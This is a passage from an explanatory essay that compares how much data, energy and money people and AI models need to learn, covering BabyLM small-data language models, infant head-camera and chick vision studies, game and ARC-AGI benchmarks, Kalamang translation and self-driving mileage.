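| | One person, twenty years | Training run of 10²⁶ FLOP | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 200 million tokens | 36 trillion tokens (Qwen 3) | 180,000 |
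| Energy, brain only | 3.5 MWh | 97 GWh | 28,000 |
| Energy, all food | 17 MWh | 97 GWh | 5,700 |
| Cost | $640,000 | $174 million | 270 |
| Computation | 6 × 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 160 |

The ratio for money is low because most of the $640,000 spent on a person pays for housing, care and teachers, which have little to do with energy. The money for a training run goes mainly to chips and electricity.

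But the final run is only part of what a model costs. Developers also pay for staff, experiments and models they never release. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that most of it went to work other than the final training of released models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year. Developers also pay for the work of human experts, and in *The data black hole at the center of AI* Patel puts the revenue of the companies that supply it at billions of dollars a year. Five billion dollars would raise and educate about 7,800 people, while the cost of the final run alone would cover 270.

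### Training cost per copy

The developer pays the $174 million once, however many copies of the model run. The cost per copy is as much as raising and educating a person if there are 270 copies, and falls to $174 if there are a million.

That comparison favors the model, because a person's education lasts longer. Someone who works for forty years costs $16,000 in upbringing and education per year of work, while a developer may replace a model after a single year. For the final run to cost as little per year of work, a model replaced after one year has to do about 11,000 person-years of work. A copy can run day and night, nearly five times as many hours as a full-time employee works, so if it gets as much done per hour as a person, about 2,200 copies would be enough. The $5 billion budget would require 64,000 copies. The developer would need enough hardware to run that many, and running them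 costs extra.

Patel makes the same point with an imaginary programmer who has to read every public repository on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, before becoming competent. Nobody would pay to train such a person, because they would reach retirement age with the reading barely started, and even if they finished, they could work on only one project at a time. A model can do all that reading within months, and the cost is then spread over billions of sessions. At 2.5 billion prompts a day, a cost of $5 billion comes to about half a cent per prompt over a year.

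Patel's argument depends on many customers wanting the same skill. Suppose it costs $6 million to hire experts and build exercises for one new skill. If 100,000 people do that work, the cost is $60 per person, but if only 50 do, it is $120,000 per person, and training a human may well be cheaper. Patel accepts this limit. Office work consists largely of common tasks, which developers can add to training one by one, but some jobs bring up problems every day that nobody could have trained for in advance. He counts software engineering among these jobs and would bet that demand for human engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

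### One person, a profession or a workforce

All of these ratios depend on how many people the model stands in for. In *The Future of Being Human, Quietly Being Defined?*, Johar reads Altman's remark as an argument about which unit of comparison is legitimate. A single person is a poor unit of comparison for a model that can draft contracts and debug software, perhaps in thousands of places at once.

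A profession seems a more natural unit. The United States has about 1.3 million lawyers, and raising and educating them cost more than $800 billion even before law school, nearly 5,000 times the cost of the final training run. But a model does not do everything a lawyer does, and lawyers use their education for decades. Spread over their careers, the cost is $16,000 per year of work, or about $21 billion a year for the whole profession. If a model did a tenth of the work, its share would be $2.1 billion a year, less than half of a $5 billion development budget, so by this measure law alone would not justify the expense.

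The whole American workforce is about 160 million people, and by the same reckoning their upbringing and education cost $2.6 trillion a year. A model would have to do only 0.2% of their work to match the $5 billion. Development costs on this scale make sense for a model that does a little of almost everyone's job, or much of the work in several large professions, but much less sense for one that serves a single specialty. So the useful unit is the amount of work the model does before its developer replaces it, regardless of who used to do that work.

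The critics who disliked the phrase "train a human" also have a point about the accounting. Parents would feed and house their children whether or not a model could draft contracts, so a society that hands legal work to machines saves, at most, the part of an education that prepares people for that work. If that part is the four years at university, priced at $120,000, the cost per year of work falls from $16,000 to $3,000. A model would then have to do about 1.7 million person-years of work to match a $5 billion budget, or about 1% of what the American workforce does in a year.

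## Training models on a child's share of data

The ratio of a model's training text to the amount a child hears doesn't show how much the model would have learned from the child's share alone. Several groups have tested this by training models on roughly that much data. The models learn most everyday grammar, but so far they gain little knowledge of the world and almost no ability to learn from a few examples.

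### The BabyLM contest

Since 2023, the yearly BabyLM contest has limited entrants to 100 million words of training text, roughly the number a child encounters by age 13. A harder division allows only 10 million. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) describes the corpus that the organizers supply. The 2024 version had 29 million words of conversation with young children, 26 million from children's stories, 20 million from film subtitles and 15 million from Wikipedia's simplified-English edition, with adult conversation making up the rest. Since 2024, entrants have been allowed to use other text if they keep to the word limit.

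The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences like "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". The model scores a point if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing earns 50%. A supplement covers conversation, such as whether an answer fits the question before it. Another set of tasks, GLUE, tests understanding, such as whether one sentence follows from another. Entrants fine-tune their models on examples of these tasks first.

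| Model | Training text | BLiMP | Supplement | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M, the organizers' baseline in 2023 | 100 million words | 75 | 68 | 70 |
| ELC-BERT, winner in 2023 | 10 million words | 80 | 67 | 74 |
| ELC-BERT, winner in 2023 | 100 million words | 85 | 77 | 78 |
| GPT-BERT, winner in 2024 | 10 million words | 81.2 | 69.4 | 76.5 |
| GPT-BERT, winner in 2024 | 100 million words | 86.1 | 76.8 | 81.5 |
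| Llama 2 70B, for comparison | 2 trillion tokens | 84 | 75 | 84 |

Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, was trained on about 15,000 times as much text as GPT-BERT, yet it did no better on grammar. Llama's scores come from the 2023 round, which *Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes, and the test changed somewhat between rounds. Hu and colleagues report that even the GPT-BERT trained on 10 million words beat their Llama benchmark, which implies that Llama scored below 81.2% on their version of the test. GPT-BERT's two-point lead therefore means little, but the two models did perform about equally well. Individual people agree with BLiMP's answers about 88.6% of the time.

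GPT-BERT learns more from its text by mixing two kinds of training. In one it predicts the next word, as chatbots' models do, and in the other it fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. A standard GPT-2, which only predicts the next word, scores about 75% after training on 100 million words. GPT-BERT scores eleven points higher, a lead about twice what either winner gained from ten times as much text. But the new training method does not account for the whole lead, because GPT-BERT's developers also chose different text.

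### Repetition and order

The early rounds limited the amount of text but not how often a model could go through it. ELC-BERT's developers made more than 450 passes through the 100-million-word corpus and more than 2,000 through the smaller one. Wilcox and colleagues retrained the 100-million-word version with only 20 passes, and its BLiMP score fell from 85% to 83%, so 20 passes were enough for most of the benefit. The score on the conversational supplement fell further, from 77% to 67%, which suggests that some skills benefit from long repetition.

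In 2024, entries that used more computation again tended to score higher. The organizers thought that training on the same text hundreds of times was unlike anything a child experiences, though people do replay some of their experiences in memory. They also thought it favored well-funded teams. Since 2025, they have limited each model to processing 1 billion words in total, including repeats, or 100 million in the smaller division, which usually means ten passes through the training data. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that under this limit, computation no longer predicted scores in either text-only division.

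Many entrants have tried to imitate childhood by sorting the text from simple to complex, an approach called curriculum learning. It was the most popular method in each of the first three rounds but was never among the most effective. In 2024, entries that used it scored 3.6 points lower after controlling for other methods, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Wilcox and colleagues connect these results to an older dispute. In 1993 Jeffrey Elman found that a small network learned sentences with embedded clauses only if it started with simple sentences or a short memory, but in 1999 Rohde and Plaut found that holding back complex sentences could hinder learning.

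Focusing training on the model's own mistakes has worked better. The 2025 winner with 10 million words was a version of GPT-BERT whose training concentrated on the hidden words it predicted least accurately. It averaged 58.3 across the language tests, against 57.3 for the best ordinary GPT-BERT. With 100 million words, the winning entry averaged 58.4, below the 63.0 reached by GPT-BERT, which the organizers had retrained under the new limit.

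*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new division for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese together. *Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) describes the entry that led this division when they submitted it. It scored 11 points above their baseline, partly because they had a large language model summarize and translate the training text. Similarly, GPT-BERT's developers took a third of their text in 2024 from Cosmopedia, a collection written by another large model. Such text stays within the word limit, but the model that wrote it was trained on far more text than any child encounters, and the small model presumably benefits from that training. These entries show how little text a model can manage with when a model trained on much more prepares it, which isn't quite the same as learning from a child's experience.

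The choice of text also affects which skills a model acquires. *Different Corpora, Different Skills* (2026) compares models trained on 10 million words of the BabyLM corpus with models trained on the same amount of text from Britannica. The BabyLM models scored 7 to 8 points higher on BLiMP but 17 to 22 points lower on entity tracking, which tests whether a model can work out what each of several boxes contains after a series of moves. Averaging the scores would have hidden most of these differences.

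### World knowledge and learning from examples

EWoK tests a model's knowledge of basic facts about the physical and social world, again by having it choose between two sentences. In 2024 most entries scored near 50%, the level of guessing, and the best, GPT-BERT, scored 58.4%. Many teams had first reported 60 to 70% because of a quirk in how the test software handled ties. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the top score on the 100-million-word leaderboard was 59.54% at the time of writing.

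Zhang and colleagues had found a similar split in 2021, when they compared models trained on 1 million to 1 billion words with one trained on about 30 billion. The models learned most of the grammar the researchers tested from 10 to 100 million words, but needed far more text to learn common-sense knowledge. Much of the text a frontier model needs therefore seems to be for learning about the world, which a child does partly through experience.

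BabyLM models are also poor at in-context learning. In 2025 the organizers wanted to replace fine-tuning in the GLUE tests, which used a lot of computation, with examples in each model's prompt, but the models could not reliably learn from them. Charpentier and colleagues point to earlier research in which the internal circuits behind this ability, called induction heads, formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. BabyLM limits training to 1 billion words, including repeats, which is about 1.3 billion tokens. The threshold comes from ordinary training on varied text, so a better method might lower it.

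This failure matters for Knoche's argument that models with a good prior learn quickly, for example when a model learns a programming interface from its documentation. Nobody in the contest has trained a model with that ability on only as much text as a child encounters, whereas a thirteen-year-old can learn a board game from a page of rules.

BabyLM models are also weak at conversation. Wilcox and colleagues report that they often produce repetitive and sometimes nonsensical text. In 2025, Askari and colleagues tested whether such models can detect when a speaker breaks the unspoken rules of conversation, for example by giving an irrelevant answer. Models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children.

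### What good grammar scores prove

Linguists who follow Noam Chomsky argue that children hear too few examples of certain constructions to learn them without some inborn knowledge of grammar. BabyLM models start without any rules of grammar, so if they mastered these constructions from about as many words as a child hears, the argument would be much weaker.

Questions are the standard example. English speakers turn "The boy who is hungry is waiting" into a question by moving the second "is" to the front. Moving the first would produce "Is the boy who hungry is waiting?" Children seldom make this mistake, although they rarely hear the kind of question that would rule it out.

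*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares the results of several such studies. BLiMP mostly tests common patterns, while a newer test, PoSH-Bench, concentrates on the disputed constructions. A GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on PoSH-Bench. If its answers were random on the pairs it had not learned, it had learned only about 30% of them. It scored barely above chance on forming questions, and increasing the training text to 50 million words did not help.

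Wilcox and colleagues had reached a more favorable conclusion after finding that average scores on the parts of BLiMP that involve disputed constructions were almost the same as on the rest. But they averaged over all the contest's entries, many of which fill in hidden words and do better on grammar tests than GPT-2. GPT-BERT might therefore beat 65% on PoSH-Bench. The low score shows that a standard model fails with this much text, but another general-purpose learner might still succeed.

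Bazin and colleagues also tested whether speech addressed to children makes better training text. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of such conversation did as well on BLiMP as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia, and other comparisons gave mixed results. They infer that models and children learn differently, since a good model of a child should respond to the kind of language the child receives. This inference is weak, because psychologists disagree about how much children need such speech, and the Tseltal infants understood words despite hearing very little of it.

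A high BLiMP score shows that a learner with no built-in grammar can pick up the common patterns of English from a child's share of text. But the model's task is easier than a child's. The model receives written words that are already separated, while an infant has to find them in a stream of sound, and it only has to rank two sentences rather than produce its own, as a child must.

### Learning from a child's-eye view

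Text also leaves out everything children see. For the SAYCam project, three families put small cameras on their infants' heads for a couple of hours a week and collected more than 400 hours of video. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of one child's video, recorded between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The network learned to give similar internal codes to a video frame and the words spoken at that moment, and different codes to frames and words from different moments.

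The researchers then gave the network a word such as "ball" and four frames from the same child's video. It chose the right frame 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored 67%. When the researchers shuffled the training data so that words no longer matched frames, the score dropped to about chance, so the network had learned from what the child saw and heard together. The network scored only about 35% on clean photographs of objects from outside the video.

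In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on a larger scale and with harder tests. They used BabyView, 863 hours of head-camera video from 31 children aged 6 to 30 months, and built test questions from the words in each model's training data. The questions cover nouns, adjectives and eight grammatical constructions. Two kinds of model performed near chance after training on BabyView. When the researchers trained the same kinds of model on a similar number of captioned photographs, the scores approached those of the original CLIP.

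The photographs had captions that described them, whereas a parent may talk about lunch while the child looks at the dog. Lin and colleagues had CLIP rate how well each utterance matched its video frame, then shuffled the utterances and rated them again. Their score is 0 if the real pairs are rated no differently from the shuffled ones and 1 if the two sets of ratings don't overlap. Captioned photographs scored 0.916, instructional videos 0.193 and BabyView 0.012. CLIP learned from web images and may miss a match in a blurred, tilted frame, so the BabyView score could be too low. But BabyView scored only 0.059 with a stronger model trained partly on video.

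These results are compatible with Vong's, because that network only had to recognize 22 common objects in the home its training data came from, and it did much worse elsewhere. The comparison with captioned photographs is more informative, because the two sets had similar amounts of data and only the captioned one worked. Present methods evidently need closely matched words and images, which children can learn without.

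The videos still cover only a small part of childhood. Vong's 61 hours were about 1% of the time the child was awake over that period. At the rate researchers measured in Denver, a child hears some 900,000 words in 863 hours, or about ten weeks of waking time. A two-year-old has therefore had about ten times as much experience as a BabyView model, and it comes from one continuous life rather than recordings of 31 children. Children and models also usually take different tests. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) addresses this by adapting ten tasks from the NIH Baby Toolbox, a set of tests for young children, for a small model trained on SAYCam video.

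### Newborn chicks and matched images

Researchers can control everything a chick sees, which they can't do with a child. Chicks walk and see well within hours of hatching, and they become attached to the first moving thing they see and try to stay near it. Justin Wood hatches them in darkness and moves them to chambers where two walls are screens. In an experiment he published in 2013, each chick spent its first week with a single virtual object, which it saw from a narrow range of angles. In the second week, one screen showed that object from a new angle and the other showed a different object. Most of the chicks went to the familiar one.

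Pandey, Wood and Wood gave artificial networks nearly the same experience in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023). They rebuilt the chamber in a video-game engine, moved a simulated chick around in it and recorded what it would have seen. They used these images to train vision transformers, a type of network with a reputation for needing huge amounts of data. The networks learned without labels, using a training rule that treated images from neighboring moments as views of the same thing. Like the chicks, the networks then recognized the object from new angles.

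Chicks seem to rely on a similar cue. Wood and Wood (2018) found that chicks raised with objects that changed abruptly were much worse at recognizing those objects from new angles than chicks raised with objects that moved smoothly.

For this one skill, the gap in data disappeared once the chicks and the networks received the same visual input. The networks did this without the visual system that evolution gives a chick before it hatches, which suggests that part of the usual gap in vision comes from training on disconnected photographs. The task was simple, though, since the networks only had to tell two objects apart. The researchers also trained a small classifier on labeled views to read out what each network had learned, and the chicks had no such help.

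### Why children might need less

One explanation for children's advantage is that they learn through several senses at once. For example, they may see, hold and taste a banana while someone names it. BabyLM tested a small part of this idea by letting entrants add any number of images to their 100 million words. In 2024 the organizers' model with images averaged 65.2 on the text tests, against 64.8 for their best model without them, so the images made hardly any difference. None of the three teams that entered the division for models with images beat the organizers' model, and the single entry in 2025 did much worse than that model.

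This is weak evidence against the explanation. The images were mostly captioned photographs, and one team argued that the organizers' ready-made image data had limited what models could learn. None of these experiments gave a model touch, taste or balance. Blind children learn language largely without trouble, as Hu and colleagues note, but sight might still make learning faster.

Another explanation is that people teach children by responding to them. In 2003 Patricia Kuhl and colleagues gave nine-month-old American infants twelve play sessions with a Mandarin speaker. Afterward the infants could tell apart two Mandarin sounds that English does not use, but infants who got the same material from a recording did not improve.

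The 2025 BabyLM contest allowed a larger model to act as a teacher. In the winning entry, the small model continued a story, the teacher graded the continuation for coherence, readability and creativity, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring continuations more likely. The entry averaged 54.4 on the language tests, barely above the organizers' 54.1, and no model with a teacher beat the best models trained on text alone. The experiment shows that grading stories adds little. Such grades are a poor substitute for a parent who follows the child's gaze and names what the child is reaching for, so social learning as children experience it remains untested.

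Children also choose much of what they experience. Held and Hein showed in 1963 that this can matter greatly for an animal. They linked pairs of kittens so that one walked around while the other rode in a basket and saw much the same things. The walking kittens learned to judge depth and to put out a paw before reaching a surface, but the passengers did so only after they had been free to move around.

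Acting may help partly because it produces better data. When toddlers pick up a toy, they turn it around and hold it close, so it fills their view. Bambach and colleagues (2018) recorded toddlers and their parents playing with the same toys, then trained networks to recognize the toys from either the toddlers' or the parents' head-camera images. The networks trained on the toddlers' images did better. A model trained on BabyView still fails, even though it has this advantage because a child aimed the camera.

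But a recording doesn't change in response to what the learner does. A child who wonders whether a cup will bounce can drop it, and one who isn't sure what "cup" means can point at something and see what the parent says. The BabyView models could not choose what they saw next. In the chick study, the simulated bird's movements did not depend on what the network had learned, yet the network still learned to recognize the object, so choosing one's own input is not necessary for every skill. It is still unknown whether this ability explains children's advantage in language, because none of these experiments trained a model that could move, handle things and ask questions for close to the length of a childhood.

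## People and machines learning the same unfamiliar task

Giving a person and a machine the same new task makes the comparison more exact, because both can work toward the same score. They still start with different knowledge, and disagreements about these experiments are mostly about how much of the results that knowledge explains.

### Video games

Games suit this kind of test because the software can record every move. In 2019, DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level at StarCraft II, above 99.8% of ranked players. Knoche calculates from the developers' figures that AlphaStar imitated about 18 years of recorded human games and then played about 13,300 years of games against itself. People can become competitive in well under a year, though few reach Grandmaster that quickly.

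Later programs need much less data. EfficientZero V2, which Wang and colleagues published in 2024, learns a model of how a game works and uses it to plan, which takes more computation but less data. It played each of 26 Atari games for 100,000 steps, or about two hours. On the usual scale, random play scores 0 and a human tester with about two hours of practice scores 1. The program's mean score across the games was 2.43, and its median was 1.29.

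A few very large wins raised that average. In *Demon Attack*, where the player shoots at waves of enemies, the program scored 23,000 points against the tester's 2,000. It beat the tester in 15 games and lost in the other 11. In *Private Eye* it scored 100 points against the tester's total of about 70,000, and in *Seaquest* it scored 2,000 against 42,000.

Knoche finds in these results that the program does best when a game rewards quick reactions with frequent points. People do better when points are rare, when they come long after the moves that earned them, or when the player has to search a maze. In *Private Eye* the player is a detective who collects clues around a city and returns stolen goods, so driving around at random earns almost nothing. A person can guess what to do from what they already know about detectives, but the program starts without that knowledge.

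Byrnes objects to counting only the two hours, because the program also trains on imagined games and goes over its recorded play many times. Human learning time already includes the time a person spends replaying a game in their head, even though they take in nothing new while doing so. Two hours correctly measures the data the program used, but leaves out most of the work it did with that data.

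In 2018, Dubey and colleagues tested how much people rely on what they already know by hiding the familiar cues in a simple platform game. In one version, plain blocks replaced recognizable objects. In others, a patterned background made it hard to see which ladders and ledges were usable, things that worked alike looked different, or the whole game was on its side, so gravity seemed to pull sideways. Most of these changes slowed people down considerably. When the researchers hid the main cues about objects all at once, the average time to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. Players moved almost at random, and many said they resorted to memorizing which moves worked.

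The researchers also trained a program with a curiosity reward. Hiding what the objects were or what they were for hardly affected it, since it had never used that information. The experiment shows that familiar cues can make a tenfold difference to a person's speed, but not whether people or the program would learn the disguised game faster, because the program played a smaller game. Even the slowest players expected objects to persist and their key presses to have consistent effects, so their 20 minutes doesn't measure how long a person with no prior knowledge would take.

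In 2021, Tsividis and colleagues built human-like assumptions into a game-playing program called EMPA. It assumes that a game contains several kinds of objects, that some of them pursue goals, and that collisions between them have regular effects. As it plays, it tracks which rules fit what it has observed, tries actions that would show which of those rules are correct, and plans by simulating the game. On 90 Atari-style games, it learned about as fast as people, within minutes of play. Standard deep-learning programs needed far more play and never learned some of the games.

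Readers of Knoche's essay disagreed about what this proves. Byrnes replied that EMPA isn't a deep-learning system and so can't show anything about deep learning. Another reader took it as evidence that much of people's advantage comes from their priors, because a known method of inference matched people once it had similar priors. That seems right for these games, but the researchers made the task easy for EMPA. They gave it a list of objects and their positions instead of a picture, and it described the rules in much the same language that they had used to write the games. It only had to choose among rules of the right kind, like the card player who knows that one feature decides everything. People learn or inherit such assumptions, and the experiment doesn't show how a neural network could acquire them.

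### Puzzles that favor people who can see

In 2019 Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles meant to test learning with as little prior knowledge as possible. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. For years people did far better than machines. LeGris and colleagues gave the puzzles to 1,729 people online in 2024, and participants solved 64% of the public evaluation set on average.

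Many of the rules in ARC's grid puzzles involve symmetry, enclosed areas or one shape hidden behind another. A sighted adult has years of practice at noticing such things, while a language model usually receives the grid as rows of digits. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025), Keya Hu and colleagues treated each grid as an image and trained an ordinary vision network only on ARC puzzles, without the text or photographs that large models learn from. The network also trained briefly on the examples given with each new puzzle. It solved 60.4% of the first ARC set, close to what people manage.

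Other small systems lead to a similar conclusion. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network that learned from about 1,000 puzzles in an hour and a half on one gaming GPU. It solved 44% of ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% of the harder ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network. It searches for short rules that reproduce the examples, guided by built-in detectors for basic patterns. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle.

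The early human lead on ARC was weak evidence that people have a better way of learning, because some of the lead came from eyesight and a machine with suitable assumptions could learn a good deal from a thousand puzzles. That lead has since disappeared. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the first set and 95.8% on the second.

### Counting actions in ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3, a test consisting of 135 small games without instructions. The player knows which actions are available but has to work out what they do, what the goal is and how to reach it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines intelligence as efficiency and measures it by the number of actions a player needs in a game it has never seen. Each action produces one new observation, so the number of actions also measures how much data the player uses.

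For a level that people typically finish in h actions and the model finishes in a actions, the score is

S = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

A model that takes twice as many actions as people to finish a level scores 25% on it, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. A game's score is the average of its level scores weighted by level number, so level 3 counts three times as much as level 1. In a game of five levels, a model that never finishes the last one can get at most 10/15, or 66.7%. ARC Prize counts only actions that change the game, so thinking between moves doesn't lower a model's score, however long it takes.

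The human figures come from 458 members of the public, who each spent 90 minutes at a test center in San Francisco. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, they had one attempt at each game and received the same information as the models. They earned about $130 plus $5 for each game they finished. For each level, the organizers take the median number of actions among the people who completed it.

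ARC Prize describes the games as "100% solvable by humans", meaning that at least two people finished each one. Across the 25 public games, people succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only two of fourteen finished one of the hardest. The median leaves out failed attempts, and a typical person would not have finished most of the games, so a model that scores 100% does better than a typical person.

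When the test came out, every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder. By November several scored close to 100%, though the result depends heavily on what information a model retains between moves. In ARC Prize's standard setup, the model retains only the notes it writes. With a "provider adapter", the software also keeps the model's earlier reasoning and condenses it when it grows too long.

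| Model | Standard setup | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the standard scores for the three most recent models. The same gap had appeared in July, when OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that keeping and condensing earlier reasoning let GPT-5.6 finish all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. Eight of the eleven people who tried that game had finished it. People don't have to write notes to remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so the adapter gives the closer comparison with a person, while the standard setup is better for comparing different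 companies' models.

With the adapter, the models learn these games in about as many actions as people need, or fewer. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Astra turned each game into a short list of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state of play, similar to what EMPA's designers had built into their program. In the standard setup, Astra scored 38.6% with medium reasoning and 62.7% with maximum reasoning, and the higher score cost less in total because the model needed fewer moves.

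An AI system can learn an unfamiliar game without any change to its model's weights. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry in which each agent tries a few actions at a time and saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files. All learning during a game happens in those files and in the prompt. The system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard with an open model on a single GPU.

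Several things limit the comparison. Chollet said a fair test must control for practice, but a model's score doesn't show how many similar games it practiced on during training. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that the main difficulty is perception rather than planning, because models receive the screen as a grid of numbers. If so, the test still partly measures perception, as the earlier puzzles did. The games are also short and follow fixed rules, and ARC Prize itself says they lack the open-endedness of the real world.

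The models used fewer actions than people, but they cost much more to run. Astra's best run cost about $19,000, or at least $170 a game, since at most 110 of the 135 games are hidden from the public. A person tried about nine games in a session and was paid about $14 a game plus the bonus. Still, games of this kind are now an exception to the claim that machines need more experience than people to learn something new.

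### Learning a language from one book

In 2023 Tanzer and colleagues tested language models on Kalamang, a language spoken by fewer than 200 people in western New Guinea. There is almost no Kalamang text on the internet, but the linguist Eline Visser has written a grammar of the language. The researchers gave the models a word list, a few hundred translated sentences and parts of the grammar. One of the researchers, who had some background in linguistics, studied the same material, which takes a person days rather than minutes to learn.

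Each translation received a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short sequences of letters it shared with a reference translation. The best model scored 44.7 when translating into English and 45.8 into Kalamang, while the person scored 51.6 and 57.0. At the time, most models could not take in the whole book in one prompt. When Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro all of it in 2024, a human rater scored the model's translations into Kalamang at about 5.5 out of 6, nearly the same as the person's. The model's translations into English scored a little over 4, compared with about 5.5 for the person's.

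This is a striking result for a single prompt, but the comparison included only one human learner. The model may also have used the book differently from a person. In 2024 Aycock and colleagues separated the book's example sentences from its explanations and found that almost all the benefit came from the examples. A model that learns mainly from examples would be at a disadvantage with a textbook that explains its subject well but has few exercises.

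Lake and Baroni (2023) made a similar comparison with more people and a smaller task. They invented a language in which made-up words stood for colored circles or for operations such as repeating the circles three times. Twenty-five people studied 14 examples, then translated new combinations of the words and got 81% right. Lake and Baroni also trained a small network on a great many other invented languages, each with different meanings for the words, so that it could practice learning a language from a few examples. On the same task, the network then did about as well as the people and made some of the same kinds of mistake. An ordinary network can therefore learn from a handful of examples as people do, but it may first need to practice on an enormous number of them.

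### Learning to drive

Driving is the most common example of the gap. In Patel's example, a teenager practices for 20 hours, which comes to 600 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a driver, more than 300,000 times as far as the teenager. Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles while supervising its driving software, nearly 17 million times as far as the teenager.

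Patel puts the difference at three or four orders of magnitude, even if we count the sixteen years before those lessons, as Knoche would. That estimate fits Tesla but is too high for Waymo's miles on real roads. Sixteen years contain about 90,000 waking hours. At 30 miles an hour, Tesla's miles would take 330 million hours, or about 3,700 times as long, and Waymo's would take 6.7 million hours, or about 74 times as long. Adding the billions of miles that Waymo's software has driven in simulation would increase its ratio considerably.

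Even these figures include many miles that the cars covered after the software could already drive, and the companies don't necessarily train on every mile. The software and a new driver also reach different levels of skill. In 2025 Waymo's own researchers compared 56.7 million miles driven by its cars with human driving and found that the cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury. New drivers crash much more often than experienced ones. In the United States there is roughly one death for every 80 million miles driven, so someone who has driven 600 miles has never met most of the dangerous situations that a driverless car must handle. A fair comparison would count only the miles the software needed to become as good as a teenager who has just passed the test, but no company has published that figure.

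Knoche adds that the network has to fit in the car. Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights at four bits each. If each of the brain's 150 trillion synapses counts as one weight, the teenager's network is nearly 5,000 times as large. Smaller networks generally need more data to reach the same level, and a car company can't enlarge the car's network by adding chips in a data center. Equating synapses with weights is only a guess, but 16 gigabytes probably isn't more than enough for the task.

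Byrnes accepts that comparing 20 or 30 hours with all those miles is unfair, because people have sixteen or eighteen years of experience before they learn to drive. He imagines a developer giving a general learning algorithm the same number of years to explore virtual worlds, watch videos and read books, followed by 30 hours in a car. Byrnes says that no algorithm known today would then be able to drive like a person. If one could, he argues, somebody would already have used it, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. He doesn't think that limited memory in the car or the price of computation explains why nobody has.

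Knoche agrees that some ideas are still missing, especially about how to learn a model of the world that carries over to new tasks. But he gives a 60% chance that something like EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person if it were much larger and had about two years of varied driving. That model would need more than 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's computer. Two years without a break is about 17,500 hours, nearly 900 times as much as the teenager's lessons but only a fifth of the teenager's waking life. If Knoche is right, the machine would need no more total experience than a person, but all of it would have to be driving, whereas most of the experience a person draws on behind the wheel comes from doing other things.

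Nobody has run either experiment. Byrnes's argument relies on nobody having succeeded. That is some evidence in such a well-funded field, but companies that wanted a safe product soon had little reason to spend years training a general learner. The head-camera experiments favor Byrnes a little, because existing methods learned almost nothing about words from the kind of video that shows what a child sees growing up.

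Patel's example of robots avoids the problem of small onboard computers. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, but robots trained on millions of hours of recorded demonstrations still can't do complex, open-ended work by themselves. The person also has a head start here, because they already know what a cup is for and only have to learn the controls. But the arm can do the job when a person controls it, so most of what is missing must be in the software.

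### Adding one more skill

Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that even pretrained models learn new skills inefficiently. His evidence is that developers hire hundreds of experts for each skill. He notes that the job listings are remarkably specific. One is for specialists to convert old documents into polished Word files, and another is for lawyers to write realistic securities filings.

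His explanation is that reinforcement learning strengthens good answers the model already produces some of the time. If the model never produces a good answer, there is nothing to strengthen, so experts have to supply examples first.

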